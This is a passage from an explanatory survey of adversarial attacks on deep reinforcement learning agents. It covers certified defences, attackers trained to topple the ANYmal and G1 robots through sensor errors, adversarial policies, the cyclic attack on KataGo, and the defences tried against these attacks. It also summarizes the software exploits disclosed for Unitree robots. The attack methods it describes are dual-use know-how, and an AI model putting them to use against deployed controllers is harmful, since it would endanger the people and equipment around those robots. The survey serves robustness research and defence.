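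In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the agent with the highest return without an attack had the lowest return under attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports a similar conflict. In theory, a policy can be both robust and good at its task, but ordinary policy-gradient training tends to converge to policies that perform well but are easy to attack.

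All these methods protect the return, but RAT showed that an attacker may have a different goal. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe et al., 2026) proposes a defence against attackers who try to induce a particular behaviour. Its analysis found that a policy's sensitivity matters most early in an episode, so the defence applies its smoothness penalty most strongly then.

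### What a certificate promises

Testing a defence against many attackers can't rule out a stronger one. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that covers every attacker within the budget, including those that know the defence. RADIAL trains agents with provable bounds, but this gives no certificate for observations the agent hasn't met yet, so Oikarinen and colleagues avoid calling it a "certified defence".

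Randomized smoothing can certify the return of a whole episode. The agent adds fresh random noise to every observation before acting. A change that is small compared with the noise hardly alters the mix of inputs the policy receives, so it can't alter the results much either. Aounon Kumar and colleagues extended this idea from classifiers to agents in 2021 under the name policy smoothing. If a share p of noisy episodes reaches a given score without an attack, then under attack the share is at least

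$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here σ is the spread of the noise, B is the total Euclidean size of the attacker's changes over the episode, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Suppose 90% of episodes reach 15 points with σ = 0.2. At least 78% still will if B = 0.1, but the guarantee drops to 24% if B = 0.4.

These budgets are small. Spread evenly over 400 images of 84 × 84 pixels, B = 0.4 allows a change of only 0.00024 per pixel. The perturbation of 0.001 that often halved scores in 2017 would need a B of about 1.7, which leaves practically no guarantee. More noise would strengthen the guarantee, but the agent must still be able to play with that noise added. RoAd-RL's noise defence used σ = 0.01, so altering a single SAC observation by 0.05 would cut a 90% guarantee to about 0.01%.

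CROP, which Fan Wu, Linyi Li and colleagues also published in 2021, can certify single actions. It averages the Q-values over many noisy copies of an observation. If the best action's average is far enough above the others, no change to the observation within a calculated distance can alter which action is chosen. CROP can also bound the return by following every action an attacker might cause, but the number of possible games grows exponentially with their length.

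A smoothing certificate applies only to the noisy policy in the environment where the researchers tested it. It holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%, because they estimate p from a limited number of runs. It also covers only changes within the budget, which can exclude changes that a person might not notice. For example, moving one white pixel on a black screen by one position changes two pixels completely. This change has a Euclidean size of 1.41, more than three times the 0.4 that the example allowed for an entire episode.

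### Blurred, shifted and brighter screens

Ezgi Korkmaz has argued in a series of papers that robust training gives a false sense of security. In the paper on shared directions, Korkmaz calculated perturbations on ordinary agents and applied them to agents trained with the smoothness regularizer. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm, the perturbations scored 1.0 in Pong, 0.76 in Bank Heist and 0.40 in Road Runner, while random noise of the same size scored at most 0.06. The attacker needed no access to the robust agents. However, Korkmaz limited the Euclidean size of the perturbations, whereas the regularizer's budget covers the change to each pixel.

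Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, went further and used no calculated perturbations. She shifted the screen by a pixel or two, rotated it by a few degrees, blurred it, tilted its perspective, added compression marks or changed its brightness and contrast. The performance of ordinary agents collapsed under these changes. In James Bond, a change in brightness and contrast had a harm score of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a Carlini–Wagner perturbation. The brightness and contrast change also left the screen much closer to the original (0.01 against 0.26) by a measure designed to match human judgement.

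Her more surprising claim is that robustly trained agents cope worse than ordinary ones. She compared ordinary, regularized and RADIAL agents under six kinds of change in Bank Heist and Pong. In 33 of the 36 results, the performance drop was above 0.9. The agents failed almost completely in nearly every test, so the comparison can't show which is more fragile. The three smaller drops were all for the regularized agent. Blurring Bank Heist reduced its performance by only 0.003, compared with 0.983 for the ordinary agent and 0.985 for RADIAL.

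Korkmaz's evidence for her claim comes from a further test in which she varied the strength of each change. Raising the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 made the robustly trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent. She suggests that robust training protects agents against fine-grained patterns but makes them more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness. Her measurements confirm that the two kinds of change affect different spatial frequencies, but they don't establish that the training caused the weakness.

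The best reply is that these methods are meant to provide robustness only within their stated budget. Such agents typically train with a budget of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A brightness change of 3.1 is about three times that, and shifting an image by one pixel can change some pixel values by the full 255 levels. In their paper on RADIAL, Oikarinen and colleagues had already written that it addresses only one kind of robustness, and warned that terms such as "certified defense" could mislead people outside the field.

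This reply explains why a robust agent can still fail, but not why it would fail where an ordinary agent succeeds. If robust training makes agents more sensitive to brightness, it could make a robot with a camera less safe in everyday use, even though its guarantee still holds. Settling this would require tests on more games, with changes mild enough that some agents still perform well.

Korkmaz (2024), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe*, adds that robust agents generalize less well than ordinary ones. Oikarinen and colleagues' results show no such gap in two of three games with computer-generated levels. After training on 200 levels, ordinary and robust (RADIAL) agents did equally well across the full range of levels in FruitBot (26.1 each) and CoinRun (6.7 each). In Jumper, the ordinary agent did slightly better (4.2 against 3.9).

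*Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (2023) responds to the same criticisms by trying to detect perturbations instead of training against them. The poor results of RoAd-RL's detector, which relied on simple statistics of recent observations, don't rule out this approach. But any detector has to avoid false alarms and withstand attackers who know how it works.

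### Damage to the other action values

Korkmaz's most recent criticism is that robust training inflates the Q-values and scrambles the order of the actions the agent doesn't choose (*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, ICLR 2026).

Part of the argument is a proof for linear Q-functions. Take two states a distance of 1 apart. In the first, action 1 has a value of 0.005 and action 2 has a value of 0. In the second, their values are 0.8 and 1. A linear function that matches these values switches its preference from action 1 to action 2 at a distance of about 0.024 from the first state, so it is not robust to perturbations of up to 0.05. Korkmaz shows that a function which raises the first state's values to 0.8 and 0.7 is robust and still picks the right action, but it overestimates the better action's value by a factor of 160.

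Accuracy and robustness can therefore conflict, but robustness doesn't require inflated values. Lowering the value of action 2 from 0 to −0.006 in the first state would also make the function robust to that budget, without overestimating anything. A second proof is more damaging, because it shows that wrong values can score better on the training objective than true ones. The penalty lowers the value of the second-best action, which can then fall below that of a worse action. In Korkmaz's example, true values of 1, 0.2 and 0.18 could become 1.1, 0.18 and 0.198.

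To test this on Atari games, she made agents take their second-ranked or lowest-ranked action in a random share of states. The table gives the average loss over all shares, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the largest possible loss.

| Game | Ordinary: second-ranked | Ordinary: lowest-ranked | Robust: second-ranked | Robust: lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.191 | 0.398 | 0.449 | 0.311 |
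| Road Runner | 0.247 | 0.393 | 0.414 | 0.345 |
| Freeway | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.351 | 0.241 |

For the ordinary agents, the second-ranked action was the less harmful one in every game, as it should be, but for the robust agents it was the more harmful one. The robust agents could still score well because the order of the lower-ranked actions doesn't affect an agent that always takes its top-ranked action. The incorrect order matters when something prevents the agent from taking that action, or when another program uses the Q-values to judge how dangerous the alternatives are.

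## A walking robot brought down by small sensor errors

The attackers that toppled Hopper and Ant worked on simulated robots. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried a similar approach on a real ANYmal, the four-legged robot that STAR had attacked in simulation. Its controller, a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, rarely failed in the field. CERBERUS, the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, had used it in that competition for robots in real underground environments. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether disturbances no larger than those the robot might meet in ordinary use could still make it fall if they came in the worst possible order.

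### Why random disturbances seemed to be enough

ANYmal's policy, like the InnoCube satellite's, was trained in simulation with domain randomization. For a walking robot, this means varying properties such as friction and mass, adding noise to the sensor readings and pushing the body at random. Because these conditions vary unpredictably, the policy has to learn movements that work in all of them. Since the training already includes wrong readings and unexpected pushes, it seems reasonable to expect it to protect against small sensor errors as well.

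Training with random disturbances leaves a weakness because they rarely form a harmful pattern. Suppose the robot falls only after seven correct pushes in a row, where each push can go in four directions and the correct one depends on the position of the legs at that moment. Random pushes would get all seven right about once in 16,000 attempts. Training maximizes the average return, so such a rare fall has little effect on the policy. An attacker that can observe the legs can choose the correct direction every time.

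Shi and colleagues trained a walking policy with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. They then trained an attacker with the same 100-newton limit, and it still made the robot fall. The random pushes had helped, because toppling this policy took stronger pushes than toppling one trained without them, but they had not prepared it for the worst sequences of pushes within that limit.

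### What the attacker could change

For the ANYmal controller, the researchers based the attacker's limits on their experience running robots outdoors. The attacker could add an error of up to 3° to the robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and heading, and could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways and the commanded turning rate by up to 0.5 radians a second. In simulation, it could also push on the feet with up to 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kg, to imitate stumbling and slipping. None of these values could change by more than a tenth of its maximum per control step of 0.02 seconds, so a tilt error needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

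The attacker did not alter the joint readings because modern joint sensors are very accurate. Tilt is harder to measure because the robot has to estimate it from noisy motion sensors and a model of its own movement. Shi and colleagues compared this estimate with motion-capture data while the robot walked on a flat indoor floor. The error peaked at almost 3°, and uneven or slippery ground increases it.

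The attacker was a neural network that received the same observations as the policy. Like the earlier learned attackers, it trained with PPO and didn't need the victim's weights. Its training maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right] - \lambda \prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$$

The first term is 1 for every step on which the robot has not yet failed, so the attacker loses a point per step until the robot falls or hits its body on something. The second, r^aux, gives hints along the way:

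$$r^{\text{aux}} = c_1 g_z + c_2(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}} - 1\right)$$

Here g_z rises from −1 as the body tips away from upright, the ω terms measure how fast it is rolling and pitching, and the last sum counts any joint torque τ above its limit. A robot that is tilting and shaking is closer to falling, so the tilt and shaking terms let the attacker learn from attacks that nearly worked. The attacker's training settled after 240 rounds with all the terms, 650 without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term. It still succeeded in both of the slower cases.

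The product at the end of the objective is a smoothness penalty. Without it, the attacker learned to swing back and forth between its limits (a bang-bang strategy), which real tilt errors don't do. Each W is the weight matrix of one layer, and its norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If that sum is 2, changing every input to the layer by 0.1 can change an output by at most 0.2. With layer norms of 2, 3 and 0.5, the whole network can magnify a change at most threefold. Keeping the product small therefore makes the attack change gradually as the robot moves, which keeps its errors believable. The 2020 regularizer instead smoothed the victim, to protect it.

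### Why low reward did not cause falls

Most of the attackers in the MuJoCo experiments received the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Shi and colleagues tried this too, but their attacker failed to make the robot fall.

This happens because the reward for real walking robots includes many penalties, for example for straying from the commanded speed and for using too much torque. A robot that walks badly keeps incurring these penalties until it falls, after which its reward is 0. Suppose the robot loses 0.1 points for each step on which it stumbles. The attacker then gains 0.1 points for each of those steps and nothing after a fall, so its best strategy is to keep the robot walking badly for as long as possible. The attacker learned roughly this strategy, causing poor speed tracking and high torques. Hopper earned points mainly for moving forward, so the attacker benefited from making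 it fall, which cut off future reward.

The attacker also failed to topple the robot when the researchers kept the hints but removed the one-point penalty for each step the robot survived.

### Down at three degrees, upright at two

On the real ANYmal, the attacker used only tilt errors and commands, because the researchers could not reproduce its exact foot forces. With tilt errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground, both in simulation and on hardware. The researchers stopped the hardware run just before the robot hit the floor, to avoid damage. The policy takes in 341 numbers at each step, including 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground. The attacker needed to choose only six values: three errors and three commands.

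When the researchers scaled the tilt errors down to 2°, the robot stayed up, again both in simulation and in reality. The original attack was found in simulation but also worked on the real robot, so it exploited a weakness the robot really had and not just a flaw in the simulator. The 2° result is weaker evidence of a safe limit, because the researchers got it by shrinking an attack designed for 3°. An attacker trained from the start with a 2° limit might find a different sequence of errors that makes the robot fall.

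In ordinary use, the robot's tilt estimate can be off by almost as much as the attack requires. But to bring the robot down, an accidental error would have to follow a harmful pattern for long enough, and the wrong commands would have to arrive at the same time. Shi and colleagues call the risk "non-negligible" but don't estimate how often this would happen. The controller's good record suggests that it doesn't happen often.

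The researchers trained separate attackers to use commands, tilt errors and foot forces, alone and in every combination. Within the limits, no single type of disturbance toppled the robot, but every pair did, as did all three together. A command to step sideways is harmless if the robot's tilt reading is correct, and a wrong tilt reading may be harmless while the robot walks steadily. Testing each disturbance separately, as engineers commonly do with pushes, would not have revealed these falls.

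In simulation, the attacker also used the terrain. Near a staircase, it turned the robot towards the edge before attacking its balance, a step it skipped on flat ground.

Controllers that don't use trained networks can have this weakness too. Shi and colleagues used the same limits and reward to attack a model predictive controller, which plans each movement by solving equations for the robot's motion. The controller ran a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, and the attacker made it fall as well. They tested only one open-source controller, which lacks ANYmal's track record, so the result can't show which kind is safer. But it suggests that replacing the network with equations wouldn't remove the problem.

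### A thousand random pushes and a hundred volunteers

To compare the attacker with ordinary testing, the researchers used a much simpler policy that walked without seeing the ground and had no training against random pushes. The simulated robot walked forward at 0.4 m/s while something pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. They ran four standard tests:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
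- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a short impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these caused a single fall in 1,000 trials. The learned attacker, with the same force limit, succeeded every time.

Both results can be true of the same robot. If 1,000 independent random trials produce no fall, the chance of a fall under such pushes is probably below 0.3%. That figure is useful for a robot that meets random pushes, but it gives no information about the worst push, which random trials may never produce.

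People might do better than random tests, since they can watch the robot and time their pushes. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to push the simulated robot with joysticks and alter its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and three made the robot fall. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained an attacker that could not read the joints and could change its output only five times a second. It took 1.38 seconds on average to make the robot fall, while the three successful volunteers averaged 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. It also caused harder falls, in which the body rolled at 5.04 radians a second, compared with at most 2.80 for the three volunteers.

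The comparison was still uneven, because the attacker had trained over many simulated attempts and the volunteers had only five minutes. An engineer who worked on the same controller for months would surely find more. But developers often check robots by pushing them around for a while, and this evidence suggests that a short session by a competent person will usually miss the weakness.

### Repairing the controller

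The researchers then used the attacker to improve the ANYmal policy. They continued training the policy in simulation, with a 5% chance that the learned attacker's disturbances, of all three kinds, would replace the usual random ones. They kept the chance low because a robot that keeps falling can become overcautious or, like the simulated Humanoid of 2020, barely learn to walk.

After this fine-tuning, the researchers trained a new attacker, and it failed. When they raised the limit on tilt errors to 5°, new attackers still failed in simulation and on the real robot, even while an operator gave the robot extra pushes. The repaired policy also did better without an attacker. On a wet, slippery whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original policy quickly lost its balance, while the repaired one recovered. It also walked over sand, rough slopes and steep mountain paths.

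The repair barely worsened normal walking. The average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s across flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, and it fell slightly on rough ground. The average joint torque rose by 0.42 newton-metres on flat ground and fell by 1.76 on rough ground. By contrast, regularizing HalfCheetah for robustness had halved its return.

A failed second attack is informative because the same search method had beaten the original controller. But it shows only that this method found no weakness within one set of limits, and a different attack might still work. The attacker with the reversed reward had also failed, even though a better-designed attacker could topple the robot.

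The repairs also had important limits. In one experiment on the simple policy, the researchers allowed only sideways pushes in one direction, repaired the policy against them, and then let a new attacker push either way. The new attacker toppled the robot again, mostly with pushes in the direction that the first attacker could not use. In another experiment, they trained a policy without strong sideways pushes. The first attacker knocked the robot over to the left. After a repair, a second attacker knocked it over to the right, and only a second repair improved the policy's resistance on both sides.

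The attackers never altered ANYmal's 208 ground measurements, the largest unexplored area, and Shi and colleagues expect these to be vulnerable too. They also note that each training run tends to settle on a single way of attacking. Changing the attacker's reward produced other failures, such as the body hitting a front leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. The researchers do not guarantee that their method finds every weakness.

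### The same idea on a humanoid

A two-legged robot has less room for error than a four-legged one. In *Keep on Going*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Lenovo, applied adversarial training to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They trained one policy to walk over varied terrain and another to copy recorded human movements with the whole body.

Their attacker could alter more parts of the system than the one used on ANYmal, but only by small amounts. It could shift each component of the measured direction of gravity by 0.05 (about 2.9° of tilt) and each joint angle by 0.015 radians (just under 1°). For the walking policy, it could scale the ground height readings up or down by 20% and shift them by 2.5 cm. It could also disturb the policy's commands and change the motor torques by 5%.

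At every step, the attacker also decided whether to attack, and it lost some reward each time it did. This made it save its attacks for moments when the robot was vulnerable. For example, a few attacks as the robot walked from flat ground onto stairs were enough to make it fall. Training alternated between the attacker and the robot, as in ATLA, with 100 rounds for each.

The selective attacker was also better for training. An attacker that never paused was stronger, but policies trained against it lost more performance in undisturbed conditions than policies trained against the selective attacker or with domain randomization. When attacks were penalized too heavily, the attacker hardly ever attacked, and the robot learned little from it.

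In simulation, Zhang and colleagues limited random disturbances and the attacker to the same ranges. Policies trained with domain randomization succeeded in 94.4% of runs with random disturbances and in none with the attacker. Because the ranges were the same, this is the clearest evidence that the timing and combination of disturbances cause the failures. Policies trained against the attacker succeeded in 97.4% of runs with random disturbances and 95.7% with the attacker. That attacker was the type they had trained with, and a different type might do more harm.

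The researchers then tested the walking policies on the real robot, without an attacker. For each terrain, they describe five groups of ten trials.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rose from 65% to 90%. The paper calls this a 40% improvement, which is the relative gain, rounded up. Each percentage in the table should be even, because it comes from 50 trials that each end in success or failure. Half of them are odd, so the exact values are doubtful. The differences are large enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion.

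In a test of whole-body movement, the robot had to follow a 120-second dance. When trained with domain randomization, it built up errors and lost its balance after 65 seconds. Adversarial training allowed it to finish the dance, with 32% lower tracking error. These hardware results show that training against an attacker can help a robot handle ordinary ground and ordinary strain on its balance. They don't measure how the real G1 would cope if someone attacked its sensors.

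### Attacks outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a malicious attack on a deployed deep reinforcement learning controller. One may still have happened, since an operator whose robot falls over may never learn why and has little reason to publicize the fall.

The known ways of taking over walking robots exploit their software. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a fellow researcher used two flaws to take control of a Unitree Go2 robot dog. The first let them run their own code on the robot by sending it messages, because it did not check who sent them. They exploited the second by altering action programs stored in the robot's Android app. This was legitimate research, since the two bought the robot themselves and disclosed the flaws.

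The G1 has had similar problems. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported two ways to gain full control of the robot's computer, one of which starts over Bluetooth. In August 2026 it was still unclear which firmware versions fixed the flaws. According to *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026), Laflamme published the Bluetooth attack on 27 August, and it required neither pairing nor a password.

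An attacker would have to rewrite ANYmal's tilt estimate 50 times a second, which requires access similar to that needed to attack the Atari agents. Someone with that much access has no need for subtle errors, so the attack is mainly useful in practice as a test for rare accidents. A subtle attack could still appeal to someone who wanted a fall to look like a fault, or who could reach only the sensor data.

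It is hard to judge from published research how likely that is. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, reviewed 130 publications and found only a handful of experimental studies directly applicable to four-legged robots. His examples concern communication links, software flaws and a language model used to command a robot. The review excluded work on fully autonomous robots, so it could have missed attacks on learned policies. Sabouri also describes a more ordinary danger, which is that a communication delay of 50 milliseconds can make a four-legged robot mistime a step on stairs.

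## Superhuman Go programs beaten by weak opponents

The attackers that toppled ANYmal and the simulated G1 directly altered the inputs to the robot's policy. An adversarial policy can change its victim's observations only through its own behaviour, as a pedestrian changes what a self-driving car's camera records by stepping off the kerb.

### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such agents for contact games between two simulated robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The others were a penalty shootout, sumo wrestling between humanoids, and sumo wrestling between four-legged robots. Earlier researchers had trained the victims for 680 to 1,360 million steps against old versions of their opponents.

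Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's weights, which makes the adversary's task an ordinary MDP, as it was for the learned attackers of the simulated walkers. Here, however, the adversary acts by moving its own body instead of giving the victim false observations. They trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only for winning. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores and did not require the victim's weights.

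In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

To find out why, the researchers fixed the runner's reading of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so that the runner was effectively blind to the other robot. This raised the normal blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary, the blinded runner won 99% of games. The adversary had therefore been winning through the effect of its posture on the runner's observations, rather than by physically obstructing the runner.

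The blocker also needs the right posture. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so seeing something unfamiliar was not enough to make the runner fall.

The attack worked less well when the adversary had less freedom. A sumo wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims it did worse than normal opponents. The adversary also did poorly with four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the victim observes fewer numbers describing the opponent's joints (15 instead of 24). But four legs are also harder to topple than two, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

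Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying on the ground so that the runner tripped over it.

These runners and wrestlers were far less skilled than people, so their weakness might have disappeared with better training. Go was a much harder test because its best programs have been stronger than any human for years.

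### How KataGo learns and searches

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A group is "alive" if the opponent has no way to capture it, and much of the skill in Go is judging which groups are alive.

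KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, follows the design of AlphaZero. Its network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. Before choosing a move, KataGo also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time. The number of these explorations, called visits, measures how much it searches. At each position, the search follows the move a with the highest score:

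$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

Q(a) is the average value of the positions found so far after move a, P(a) is the probability the network assigns to a, N is the number of visits to the current position, n(a) is the number of those visits that went through a, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves that the network assigns a high probability but the search has rarely examined.

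Suppose c = 1, a favoured move has a probability of 0.5 and an average value of 0.6, and a neglected move has a probability of 0.01 and a provisional value of 0.5. If the first 100 visits all go to the favoured move, it still scores 0.65 against 0.60. The neglected move scores higher only after 187 visits, with 0.6368 against 0.6364, and the search then tries it. Positions several moves deep each receive only a small share of the visits, so the search can take a long time to examine an important move with a low probability.

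KataGo learns through self-play, in which both sides use the same network. After each batch of games, the policy output learns to match the moves the search preferred, and the value output learns to predict who won. The improved network makes the next searches better, which gives the network better moves to learn from. KataGo's opponent therefore always matches its strength, but also shares its habits.

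Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that, without search, the strongest KataGo network of 2022 played like a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than the best humans.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues gave their adversary what they call gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs but could not read the weights. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The attack in Kujur's *When Actions Disappear* (2026) instead deletes some of a self-play agent's legal moves, which requires control of the game.

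The adversary used a smaller network than KataGo's and learned in nearly the same way, but it played every game against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, a method the researchers call victim-play. Its network learned only from the adversary's moves, since copying KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo rather than to beat it.

They also changed the search. In self-play, a program can predict its opponent's replies by computing what it would play itself. That prediction would be wrong against KataGo, so whenever the adversary's search reached KataGo's turn, it took the move from KataGo's network. They mostly used a version that ignored KataGo's search, which would have taken a great deal of compute to simulate. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help, which suggests that it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

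An untrained adversary would lose every game to a strong KataGo, which would give it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started by training it against an early KataGo network without search. Each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold, they switched to a stronger network or allowed KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits.

The first successful adversary exploited how Go games end. It claimed one corner and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing as well. Under the computer rules KataGo trained on, it got no points for the area because the adversary's stones were still there. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, and training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The exploit is close to a technicality, and a simple rule against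 passing early stopped it completely. When the researchers trained a new adversary against the patched program, it found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates the stones.

### The cyclic attack

The attack is called cyclic because it ends with the capture of a ring of stones. It goes as follows:

1. The adversary sets up a group of stones in an area where KataGo will surround it. In one game on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this group is in the centre of the board.
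2. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring now lies between the adversary's inner group and its outer stones.
4. The adversary fills the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the inner group, which has few liberties and no way out, but it plays elsewhere.
5. The adversary fills the last liberty and captures the whole ring, which is usually large enough to decide the game.

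An amateur who looks at the board during the fourth step can see that the ring is in danger. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often just one move before the capture.

The search doesn't correct this error because it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates every position before the capture as won, the search finds the danger only by following the right moves all the way to the capture. More visits make that more likely, but the improvement is slow. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

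### Losing to amateurs

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Games with such loops are called non-transitive, and rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. This loop includes one of the strongest Go players in the world, although some researchers had argued that games like Go contain fewer loops as the players get stronger, which would make self-play a dependable way to find weaknesses.

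It also shows that Wang and colleagues hadn't just found a way to train a good Go player with less computing. Training their adversary took 2,223 days of computing on a V100, a graphics processor common in machine learning, or about 14% of what they estimated KataGo's training took.

Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but an agent that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against them.

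People can carry out the attack more flexibly. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. With that advantage, a professional would beat almost any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players later used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public. An attacker can find the weakness in an open program and use it against a closed one, so keeping a network private gives little protection here, as with the Atari agents.

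### Three defences

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where the attack was under way. He later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

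*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences by training new adversaries against each defended program. The table shows how often some of these adversaries won, with the original attack for comparison. The last column gives each adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the victim's.

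| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of victim's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defence) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
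| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, "atari" | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The figure for the original attack is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's own training used more compute. They also estimated that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits, so even the results at 512 visits are against a superhuman program.

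#### Training on attack positions

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on attack positions for a year, but the gift attack still beat it without forming a ring. In this attack, KataGo needlessly places a stone next to one of its own, which lets the adversary capture both. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but that would restore the board to its position before KataGo added its stone, and the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. A nearby adversary group that had seemed dead therefore survives, and KataGo loses the game.

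KataGo's training included this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. A human player would avoid the problem by not offering the stones. The attack weakens, however, when KataGo searches more. In February 2024, Wu added examples of this attack and a new cyclic attack to the training positions.

The May 2024 network had trained on those examples, but another cyclic adversary beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The new adversary's ring was larger and longer than the original one. The December network had lost only 27% of games at the same level of search, but to a different adversary. Measured robustness depends heavily on which adversary researchers train, so the higher loss rate doesn't show that the defence had got worse.

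#### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's attack positions came mostly from games that people had studied by hand. Tseng and colleagues instead alternated between training KataGo and training its adversary, much as ATLA did with simulated walkers. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

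Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained with, and it stayed resistant to earlier adversaries. But the adversary from the ninth round still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits.

For a fairer test, the researchers used an attacker that had not taken part in the rounds. They took a very early version of the original adversary, from before it had discovered the cyclic attack, and trained it against the final KataGo. It still found a cyclic attack. They named this attack after "atari", the Go term for stones that an opponent can capture on the next move, because the adversary leaves many of its own stones in that position. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help.

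The rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. When both used 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final defended version.

#### A different kind of network

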